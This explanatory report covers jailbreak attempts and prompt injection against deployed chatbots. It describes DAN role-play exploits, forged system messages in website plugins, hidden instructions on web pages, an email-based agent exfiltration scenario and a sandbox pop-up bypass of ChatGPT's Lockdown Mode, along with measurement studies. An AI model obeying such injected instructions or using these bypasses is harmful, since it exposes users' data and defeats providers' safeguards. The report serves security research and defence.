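# Jailbreak attempts on deployed chatbots: growing exposure, monitoring and response

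## What is a jailbreak attempt on a deployed chatbot?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and produces output its provider meant to block. The provider is the company that trains the model and serves it to users, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) or Google (Gemini). Providers forbid some uses of their chatbots, such as writing malware or planning violence, and train the models to refuse such requests. People have been looking for ways around those refusals since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A jailbreak attempt is any message or series of messages sent to get around them, whether or not it works.

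Much of the research on jailbreaks concerns a model on its own in a laboratory. A deployed chatbot, one that is open to customers, consists of a model and the systems built around it, and a jailbreak attempt has to get past those systems as well.

### The path of one message

When a user requests something the provider forbids, the message comes from an account and passes through an application. The application is sometimes the provider's own, but often it belongs to an operator, a business that builds its own chatbot or other product on the provider's model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks that a small number of models support a wide range of such products, so a weakness in one model can affect many applications and their users. The operator usually places a system prompt before the user's message. This is a set of standing instructions in plain language,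 for example to act as a concise financial assistant.

The provider may know a lot about the sender of a jailbreak attempt or very little. A direct customer has an account with a history, but thousands of people may use an operator's application through what looks to the provider like one account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a partial remedy in which operators can attach a safety identifier to their traffic. The identifier lets OpenAI trace behaviour to one end user and act against that person without cutting off the whole application.

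The next step is the input check, in which a safety classifier, a separate automated system, checks the prompt before the model answers. It can stop a message early, but it has to infer from the request alone what the answer would contain. Its accuracy also depends on how much of the conversation it receives. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends giving filters the conversation history, because a harmful aim can be spread over several messages that each look harmless.

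A message that passes reaches the model, whose safety training may lead it to refuse. The model bases its response on the conversation so far, the system prompt and any documents or web pages in its context. The account's record can also matter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity in some higher-risk uses. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a second check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

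The output check examines the chatbot's reply, which may be plainly harmful even when the request was disguised, so a disguised request can still fail at this stage. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of jailbreak detection, reports a drawback: detectors of this kind also flag toxic replies to prompts that contained no jailbreak.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of one such filter, sorts every prompt into four outcomes: the input filter blocks it, the model refuses, the output filter blocks the reply, or the user gets an answer. Some live systems have a fifth outcome, a fallback to another model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's strongest models, the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. To the user, the result may look much like an ordinary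 answer with a notice attached.

The last stage is offline monitoring, the analysis of stored conversations and account behaviour after the reply has gone out. It is too late to stop that reply, but it can draw on more information than any earlier stage. OpenAI runs automated checks that compare many conversations and detect signs of misuse too faint to notice in one exchange. Someone who splits a forbidden project into twenty permissible questions over a month may pass every live check and still stand out in the logs. How much a provider can detect this way depends on what it keeps and whether it can link one request to the next.

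### Exploit and payload

Piet and colleagues treat a hostile prompt as an exploit and a payload joined end to end. The exploit defeats the safeguard, and the payload is the forbidden request.

The "Do Anything Now" (DAN) family shows the difference between an exploit and its payload. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the first example to a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023. The user asks ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, who is free of ChatGPT's rules, and to answer everything in character. This request is the exploit, and it is harmless on its own. The user then adds a payload, such as a question about making malware or a request for a rude limerick. The basic version stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because providers kept patching against it.

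The exploit and the payload call for different kinds of detection. A payload with no exploit is a forbidden request, which a well-trained model will usually refuse. An exploit with a harmless payload does no damage, but it may show the provider that someone is testing the safeguards. Exploits can also be hard to tell from normal use. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary role-play prompts, such as those people write for games and stories, which makes them hard to pick out by meaning alone.

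Deciding whether an attempt worked also requires a rule. Shen and colleagues counted a success only when the reply answered the forbidden question. If someone asked how to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and the model only explained what a botnet is, the attempt counted as a failure. People do not always agree on the rule. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced that he or she had jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic also excludes from its cybersecurity count any trick that makes Claude reveal its system prompt, since the company already publishes those prompts.

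### Universal, narrow, and indirect

A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one, while a narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few. Universal jailbreaks are more useful to attackers because they can be reused and shared.

Piet and colleagues believed that most jailbreaks then in circulation were universal, reasoning that a single-purpose exploit takes too much effort for what it yields. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that many jailbreaks are narrow, and that nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5. These claims conflict less than they seem to. The first rests on prompts shared publicly in 2023, and people have little reason to share a prompt that unlocks only one thing. The second concerns a single, heavily guarded model three years later.

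Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. These blocked but probably harmless requests make up the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets past the safeguard only within this margin, and what it yields is very unlikely to be dangerous.

Attempts also differ in length. In a single-turn attempt, the exploit and payload arrive in one message. In a multi-turn attempt, the attacker reads each reply and adjusts, perhaps starting with something innocuous and escalating gradually. OpenAI tests for both, with a fixed set of hostile prompts and with automated attackers that probe and adapt. Multi-turn attempts take more effort and are harder to copy, but a filter that judges messages one at a time is poorly suited to catching them.

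In all these cases the user is the attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else plants hostile instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model may act on them, so the user is closer to being the victim. The underlying problem, according to NIST, is that language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels, so text the model should only read can work as a command. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing. Indirect prompt injection needs a different response from a jailbreak, because banning the user's account would punish the wrong person.

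Jailbreaking overlaps with what OpenAI calls "direct" prompt injection, in which users themselves try to override the instructions of an operator or provider.

### Four quantities that move separately

A claim that jailbreaking is getting worse could mean that people make more attempts, that attempts form a larger share of all messages, that they succeed more often, or that a success allows more harm. The invented figures below show how much these four measures can diverge as one chatbot grows.

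| | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 million | 500 million |
| Share that are attempts | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Attempts | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | 0.4% |
| Successes | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Average harm per success (arbitrary units) | 1 | 3 |
| Total harm | 2,000 | 3,600 |

Attempts triple while their share of traffic falls, because ordinary use has grown faster still. Better safeguards cut the success rate to a fifth, so successes drop by 40% in spite of all the extra attempts. Yet total harm goes up, since the later model is more capable and each success is worth more to the person who gets it. A headline about any one row would be true and could easily mislead. (The table treats each attempt as one message. Multi-turn attempts spoil that, and a count of conversations or of accounts would give other figures.)

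Researchers publish the attack success rate more often than any other number, but it is also the hardest to interpret. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge, human or automated, marks as successful. The rate depends on which forbidden requests the testers chose, what the attacker was allowed to do, how good the judge is, and how the testers combined repeated tries. Comparing two such rates can be like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

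Repeated tries can greatly raise an attacker's chance of success. If one try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the later month's rate of 0.4%, a hundred tries give about a 33% chance. Real tries are not independent, because some requests are much easier to unlock than others, but repetition still raises the chance of success. A system with a 0.4% success rate per try could therefore have a 33% success rate against an attacker who makes a hundred tries.

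Judges also make mistakes. In the Jev study, a keyword-based detector recorded a refusal when the model had given a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. Even an accurate judge measures only whether the model produced the forbidden output. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that existing work on automated scoring has not shown that scores measure realised harm.

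The harm from a successful jailbreak depends on what else the attacker could have used. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have been serious, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it.

### Error rates

A provider can count only the messages its classifiers flag, so it never knows the true number of attempts. A classifier's false negative rate is the share of hostile messages it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags.

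Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. The earlier month in the table has 100,000 hostile messages among 100 million. A classifier that misses 2% of the hostile messages catches 98,000. If it also flags 1% of harmless messages, it raises 999,000 false alarms, and about 91% of the messages it flags are harmless. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 99,900 false alarms, still slightly more than the number of hostile messages it catches. Treating every flag as an attempt would therefore overstate the number of attempts by a factor of about two at the 0.1% rate and eleven at the 1% rate.

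For a given classifier, setting the threshold to miss fewer jailbreak attempts also makes it flag more harmless messages. Piet and colleagues hold that a detector is usable only if its false positive rate is exceptionally low. Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives for Fable 5, by widening the safety margin, so that it could release a model with strong hacking skills to the public. The right balance depends on the harm that a missed attempt would allow, so it can differ between biology and insults.

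### Why release differs from the laboratory

Before a launch, providers pay for red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break the safeguards. These testers can get information that real attackers lack. OpenAI's internal teams could read Astra's written reasoning and the company's private safeguard policies, and its outside testers learned which layer of safeguards had blocked them.

Test scores are still poor predictors of how models behave in live use. On one fixed set of high-risk biology prompts, OpenAI found that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. Automated attackers had generated the prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models, and the test ran without the classifiers that protect the live product. OpenAI says the older models' results do not represent real traffic. The scores therefore don't measure how often Sol helped malicious users in practice, or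 how often Astra will refuse new attacks.

After release, the provider no longer chooses the attackers. It does not know their skill or aims, and no test budget limits how often they try. But every failed try on a monitored account leaves a trace that can lead to a restriction or a ban.

People also share the jailbreaks they discover. On JailbreakChat, a public website that collected exploits in 2023, users voted working ones up and failed ones down, which helped people who could never have devised a jailbreak find one that worked. Shen and colleagues found that some Discord users, by contrast, asked each other not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

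Chatbots also gain features such as web browsing, email access and the ability to act on a user's behalf, each of which gives hostile text another way to reach the model. OpenAI published Astra's safety report on September 3, 2026, and by September 29 had added an appendix on always-on agents built on the same model. Defences also change, at different speeds. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, as Piet and colleagues note, and its built-in refusals can lag months behind the newest attacks, whereas a provider can update a separate classifier far more often.

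## Why does a chatbot's exposure to attack grow after release?

A chatbot can become more exposed to attack after release even if its underlying model does not change. As more people use it, more of them try to break it, and the exploits they find stay in circulation. The provider connects the model to websites, inboxes and payment accounts, and other companies build products on it that the provider does not run. These changes add opportunities for attack, even when each attempt is less likely to succeed.

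### More users, more tries

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about a third in roughly ten months, from just over 900 million in February to over 1.2 billion by early December, when more than 100 million of them were paying. These user counts come from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news flash that relays a Bloomberg report.

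These figures count users, not attempts. If a constant share of users try to jailbreak the chatbot, attempts also grew by about a third. Records of real chats could show whether the share stays constant. Even if it does, growth matters because a safeguard that almost never fails will eventually fail if people test it often enough.

The formula for one attacker's repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also works for a whole user base if n counts everybody's attempts together and the attempts are independent. For a safeguard that fails once in a million tries, the results are:

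| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 10 |

When p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of successes. If a provider makes its safeguard ten times stronger, a tenfold increase in attempts cancels the improvement. If one user in 10,000 made one attempt a week, ChatGPT's February audience would have made a million attempts in about eleven weeks, and its December audience would do so in a little over eight.

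### Attackers learn from each other

Real attempts are not independent, and the ways in which they depend on each other pull in different directions.

Most exploits don't work, and repeating a bad one achieves very little. Suppose that one exploit in a thousand works, and only once in a thousand tries on average, while the other 999 never work. The average success rate is one in a million. If every attempt independently had that chance, a million attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But an attacker who picks one exploit at random and repeats it a million times has only a 0.1% chance, because the exploit is almost certainly one that never works. If a thousand people each pick an exploit at random and try it a thousand times, they also make a million attempts, but the chance that somebody succeeds is about 47%. In this example, the variety of exploits matters much more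 than the number of times each is repeated, and a growing user base brings more variety.

One attacker's success can raise the odds for everyone else. The working exploit in this example succeeds a thousand times as often as the average one. If its discoverer posts it, the next million attempts could all use it and produce about a thousand successes instead of one. Attackers also learn from failures, since a refusal can show which part of a prompt triggered the safeguard. The formula therefore shows fairly well why a first success becomes likely, but gives a poor estimate of how many follow.

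Providers also learn from attacks. The software developer Simon Willison, writing about OpenAI's defences against prompt injection, points out that the provider of a central service can monitor all its users for new attack patterns, so a successful attack should work only briefly. He still calls 99% protection a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that get through. Fast detection limits how often an attack is copied, but it doesn't protect the first people the attack hits.

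Old exploits can also remain partly effective against products they weren't designed for. In November 2024, Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* tested well-known techniques from published research on 17 popular chatbot and text-generation sites. It used eight strategies, with five prompts for each, and ran every prompt five times. All 17 products were vulnerable to at least some of the attacks. Putting the request in a story worked in 52% to 74% of attempts, depending on the goal of the attack. DAN prompts, by then almost two years old, still worked in 7.5% to 9.2% of attempts.

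The DAN result indicates that providers had made a famous exploit much less effective but had not eliminated it, and an attacker can try a long list of such weakened exploits with almost no effort. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks. Its tests are also two years old, so the rates are no guide to current products. Some of the 17 products tested may have run on the same model, so the result shows that exploits carry over between products, but not how well they carry over between models.

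### New ways in

The first version of ChatGPT read only what its user typed. An uploaded file or image can contain text someone else wrote. A chatbot with memory can carry a hostile instruction from one conversation into later ones. Browsing exposes the model to the author of any page it visits, and access to email exposes it to anyone who knows the user's address. Permission to buy things or sign in to websites exposes the chatbot to less new text but increases the harm a successful attack can do.

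OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent, meaning an AI system that can take actions, to answer the emails that arrived overnight. One email, sent by an attacker, contains text that misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need the user's password, because the user has given the agent access to the inbox. OpenAI adds that the risk increases as AI systems get more sensitive data and take on longer tasks with more initiative.

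Products moved quickly in that direction in the second half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, from August users on two paid plans could set tasks to start when a Gmail or Slack message arrived or when someone changed a proposed piece of code on GitHub. An outsider could then set the model to work by sending an email, although any action that needs approval waits for the user. The same update let ChatGPT work on websites where the user had signed in.

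Personal agents go further, since they keep working between conversations. Meta launched Muse on September 8, and Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet on October 21 (Faisal, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, 2026). OpenAI released its version, Dots, in late September to subscribers paying $100 a month, then opened it to the $20 plan and to users in Europe on December 2. Dots can browse, send emails and make purchases, depending on the accounts a user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). It is on by default for large organisations on OpenAI's Enterprise plan (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

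Dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). An injection that reaches the dot during that time could use the access the user has already approved to act on the site. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reported that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. This would give them another input.

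### Hostile instructions on the live web

A connected agent is in danger only if it reads hostile text, and two measurements from 2026 give some idea of how often that might happen. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Those pages were on 285 website hosts, roughly one in 87,000.

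The team found another 3,300 or so injections through two services that scan internet-connected servers, for a total of about 15,400. More than half tell an AI reader to produce junk, such as random numbers. About 4,100 try to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 try to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Around 1,500 promote a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 ask for secrets or hidden instructions. These categories overlap because one injection can have several aims. Site operators wrote 78% of the total, so most of the injections seem to reflect a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages.

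Most of these instructions would also fail. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8%, when smaller models received a page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact, which helps them tell a hidden comment from the main text.

Google ran a similar search on several monthly crawls and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers matched known phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match and then checked the results by hand. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute count, so the increase could be from a very small base. The researchers thought most of the attempts to steal data or delete files looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. They expect attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are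 becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work.

The security company Forcepoint, by contrast, found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases. But people who copy a line from a blog post would produce the same repetition, so it doesn't show on its own that anyone is organising the attacks.

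A more serious limitation of both web searches is that they looked for known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections try to override the model's task directly, but their search terms were built to find something close to that. OpenAI observes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people, more than simple overrides. Both searches would miss a plausible request with no telltale phrase. Neither search covers private email, and Google's crawl leaves out most social media. The counts are best read as a minimum for the public web, and they tell us very little about what arrives in an agent's inbox.

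### The preview window that got round Lockdown Mode

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker has to get hostile text to the model and then get the data out. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, mainly targets the second step. OpenAI announced it in February 2026, as eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reported, and introduced it in ChatGPT in June. It limits outgoing network requests that could carry private information to an attacker. It does this partly by turning off live browsing, agent mode and a research tool, as Constantin described in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (2026).

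In November 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, described in The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). ChatGPT can show a working preview of a web page inside a conversation. Because such a page can contain harmful code, OpenAI ran the preview in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that cannot read the application's data or contact outside servers without the user's consent. ChatGPT blocked direct attempts to open a new window from the preview, but the sandbox's settings still allowed pop-ups, and Check Point found an indirect way to open one. The pop-up was outside the sandbox, and Lockdown Mode's limits did not apply to it.

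An attacker could have delivered the page through a crafted prompt, a customised version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. In the desktop application, the page could have sent chat data out without the victim clicking anything. The attacker also controlled the pop-up's content, so they could have disguised it as a ChatGPT update and persuaded the user to install malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, almost seven weeks before The Hacker News reported the details.

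This flaw was in the software that displayed the model's output, so better safety training would not have fixed it. A week earlier, another security firm, Parameter Labs, had described a separate flaw in the same preview component. An attacker could share a chat by public link and, once the victim opened the preview, run code with access to the victim's logged-in account.

### Chatbots built by other companies

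OpenAI could repair its own application, but it has much less control over the many small businesses that put a chatbot on their website with a plugin, a ready-made add-on that passes visitors' messages to a commercial model. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 such plugins in *When AI Meets the Web*. They installed each one on a test site to see how it worked and searched an August 2024 web crawl for traces of it. They found the plugins on 10,417 websites, including those of local governments, universities and airports. By April 2025 the number had risen to 17,474.

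The most common weakness was in how plugins handled the chat history. A request to a model consists of messages labelled by role: "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the visitor's messages and "assistant" for the chatbot's earlier replies. In 8 of the 17 plugins, which about 8,000 of the websites used, the visitor's browser sent the whole history with every new message and the plugin never checked it. A visitor could therefore forge the chatbot's earlier replies. In seven of the eight, a visitor could also forge system messages, which providers train models to give the most authority.

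To measure the effect, the researchers asked chatbots on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin for their system prompts. A plain request worked on 1% of them, and a request with a forged system message worked on 56%. The team then built a simulated shop assistant, tested it with 11 models, and tried to make it write computer code, which was outside its job. With a lax system prompt, an attack in the user's role succeeded in 10% of runs, one with a forged assistant message in 59%, and one with a forged system message in 98%. The 98% figure covers only the five OpenAI models, because the others didn't accept extra system messages. A system prompt that explicitly banned coding cut the three rates to 0%, 15% and 24%.

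When a shop's chatbot writes code for a visitor, the harm is limited, but the visitor gets free use of a model that the shop pays for, and criminals resell hijacked access of that kind. Attacks can do more harm when a chatbot has tools that let it take actions. The most popular plugin added tools in February 2025, and two months later 144 chatbots were using them for tasks such as searching the web, booking appointments and looking up orders. A stricter system prompt did not stop the researchers from misusing a tool to send a false notification.

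Plugins also allow indirect injection. Fifteen of the 17 can copy text from the operator's website into the chatbot's context without separating the operator's own text from customer reviews. To test whether this happened in practice without planting anything hostile, the researchers picked 100 online shops at random and asked their chatbots about complaints in existing reviews. Thirteen answered with details that only the reviews contained, so a malicious review could have reached those chatbots the same way.

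*Wild Chatbots*, an earlier, undated poster by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues from the same project, reported 20 plugins on 3,094 websites. Eight of the plugins were weak, and these appeared on more than 1,500 sites. The later figure of 8,000 is higher mostly because that crawl searched 38 million domains instead of about four million. The poster's crawl was from July 2024, only a month before the later one.

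The researchers warned the developers in October 2024, but most were slow to fix the weakness. The most popular plugin moved the chat history to its own servers by December, which protected about half of the affected sites. The second most popular began to log a warning when it detected forged messages but left the weakness in place because some customers relied on being able to edit the history. The other six had not fixed it when the paper came out. By the paper's counts, the seven unrepaired plugins spread from about 3,800 sites in August 2024 to about 5,700 in April 2025, which offset nearly half of the benefit of the one full repair.

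### Forces in the other direction

Several developments reduce exposure. Most clearly, newer models resist familiar attacks better, as the decline of DAN suggests. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 showed a low failure rate for injections typed directly into the chat, the oldest route, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, the routes that providers are now adding.

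More capable models can be easier to hijack. Some plugins paste website text straight into the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues used this setup to hijack several of the larger models of early 2025 in nearly every run, while most of the smaller ones resisted. The researchers think the larger models were more vulnerable because they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Adam Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem a company can solve just once.

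Narrower permissions limit the damage even if the model fails to detect an attack. ChatGPT's agent can work while logged out of websites, and it asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase. In the United States, Dots buy things through a feature called Wallet, also with the user's approval (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Approvals protect people only if they read what they approve, and people who delegate a chore to save time may be tempted not to. Plugin makers can also reduce the risk with little effort. When Kaya and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a chatbot's tools to forbid common tricks, attacks succeeded 40% to 75% less often.

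Removing a feature eliminates the exposure it created. Lockdown Mode removes features for individual users, but it is optional, and those who turn it on lose the browsing and agent functions that many of them pay for. Some exposure also disappears because operators neglect their chatbots. When Kaya and colleagues visited 200 of the websites in their list, only 125 had a working chatbot. Some operators had run out of OpenAI credit, and two chatbots had stopped answering because the provider had retired their model.

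## Do public chat records show more or harder attacks over time?

Public records don't show whether jailbreak attempts make up a growing share of what people send to chatbots. The exploits people posted online grew longer during 2023, and ChatGPT became much better at refusing them late that year. The largest study of actual conversations found no rise in the complexity of what users wrote, but its trend data end in spring 2024. Newer collections count things too different to form one series.

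### The exploits people shared in 2023

Shen and colleagues, who traced the DAN family, studied the prompts people share with each other, not the chats in which they use them. They gathered 15,140 prompts, dated December 2022 to December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified jailbreaks mostly by users' own tags, and counted 1,405, or 9.3%. Three people who labelled a sample of 400 prompts agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

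Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, and the most prolific refined and posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days.

The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and found 131 families. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger families.

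The places where people shared exploits also changed. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites such as FlowGPT supplied more than 75%. Part of this shift may come from the choice of sources, since some went quiet during the year. But the researchers also saw that people had begun to offer an exploit and a model together as a service on these websites, which visitors could use without knowing how the exploit worked.

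The average jailbreak had 555 tokens (the word fragments that models process), about one and a half times as many as an ordinary shared prompt. Jailbreaks grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released new versions of its models. Users seem to have been adding material to get past stronger safeguards, but the correlation between length and success was weak and not statistically significant.

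To measure success, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined them with 390 forbidden questions, asking each combination five times. They ran this test on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | With a jailbreak, average | With the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
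| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the questions covered topics such as political campaigning and legal advice, which OpenAI's policy restricted but the model often answered anyway. By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak added than the same question asked plainly. It refused to add 1 and 1 when the request came with one of these prompts. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak prompts themselves, whatever request came with them.

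That safeguard depended heavily on wording, so OpenAI had blocked the familiar versions of these exploits but not the underlying techniques. Small random changes to the text raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and three prompts from smaller families worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

### Two million conversations

The forum prompts show which exploits were available. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines what people typed into chatbots, using 2,224,629 conversations pooled from six public datasets. About nine in ten came from two of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their chats. The smaller datasets include conversations posted on the site ShareGPT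 and records of two red-teaming contests at the DEF CON hacker conference.

The paper defines a jailbreak by its outcome, as any conversation that produces harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, on the grounds that intent is too hard to measure in such records. In practice, the classification relied on software that scores text for toxicity. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's text scored above 0.5 (36,288 cases), as a failed one if only the user's did (73,941), and otherwise as normal. By this rule, 5.0% of the conversations were jailbreaks, and a third of those succeeded.

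They then sampled 103,981 conversations, balanced as far as possible across datasets and types, and computed 12 measures of complexity. These included length, vocabulary variety, readability, how far a compression program could shrink the text, and how predictable it was to a small language model. The researchers had expected jailbreak attempts to use more elaborate language than ordinary conversations.

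To compare two groups they used Cliff's delta. Pick one text at random from each group, X from one and Y from the other, and

δ = P(X scores higher than Y) − P(X scores lower than Y).

A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that every text in one group scores higher than every text in the other. Values between −0.15 and 0.15 counted as negligible in the study. Across 36 comparisons (12 measures for each pair of conversation types), the average delta was 0.016. Only three fell outside the negligible range, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations: length (0.20), variety of vocabulary (−0.18) and compression (−0.16). Even the largest difference is modest, since a delta of 0.20 means that a text from the wordier group is longer than one from the other group about 60% of the time.

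Dedicated jailbreakers did not differ much from the general public either. The largest differences were between the two DEF CON contests, whose participants came from the same community.

Of the six datasets, only WildChat has dates covering a long enough period to show changes over time. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly level. The toxicity of the chatbot's replies fell in June 2023 (δ = −0.217) and stayed down, apart from a slight rise in the last month. The paper attributes both changes to updates of OpenAI's models.

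They conclude that attack complexity has a practical limit. Users are "stuck" at about the level of ordinary conversation, perhaps for linguistic or cognitive reasons, while safeguards keep improving. If so, developers can aim for a lasting defence against jailbreaks written by people and need not prepare for endless escalation. They call this balance fragile because a more sophisticated method from academic research could spread to people who would never have devised it, so they urge care in publishing such methods.

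### Is there a ceiling?

Creo and colleagues' labels identify toxic exchanges, which are not the same as attempts to defeat a safeguard. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets a civil reply counts as a failed jailbreaker, but one who politely asks for malware as part of a story counts as normal, even if the model supplies the code in neutral prose. ToxicChat, another dataset of real conversations, labels toxicity and jailbreaking separately. An audit in *CourtGuard* (2026) found that merging the two into a single verdict can cause systematic disagreement, especially when the model has refused a jailbreak.

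Work by Piet and colleagues suggests how large the gap might be. They wanted harmless examples for their detection study, so they checked about 19,700 WildChat prompts for hidden jailbreaks. They generated a reply to each with Mistral and read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose replies an automated filter flagged as toxic. Only 54 of these, or 4.5%, were jailbreaks. Their filter and model differed from those in Creo and colleagues' larger study, and they were mainly interested in universal exploits, so this figure doesn't directly measure how often the larger study's label is right. But if the true figure is close to that, most of the larger study's "jailbreakers" were being rude or writing explicit fiction, which would help explain why their language was about as complex as everyone else's.

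The complexity measures score each message separately, so an attack spread over ten plain messages gets a low score. They can also fail to capture the cleverness of a short prompt in everyday words. The growing length of the forum prompts is compatible with the flat trend in WildChat, because posted exploits are polished templates and few of the toxic chats may have contained one.

As further evidence for a ceiling, Creo and colleagues report that none of their measures follows a power law, a pattern in which a few extreme values dwarf the rest. This doesn't establish an upper limit, because the two alternatives they tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either. Some of the measures also could never follow a power law. For example, the number of different words divided by the total number of words cannot exceed 1.

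The fall in the chatbot's toxicity is also hard to attribute to growing resistance to jailbreaks. Toxicity fell in June 2023, but in Shen and colleagues' tests the June version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks barely better than the March version. The November version resisted them much better, but WildChat shows no matching drop in toxicity around then. The two sets of results could still be compatible, since WildChat also used GPT-4 and may not have switched to the new GPT-3.5 right away, but it is more likely that they measure different things.

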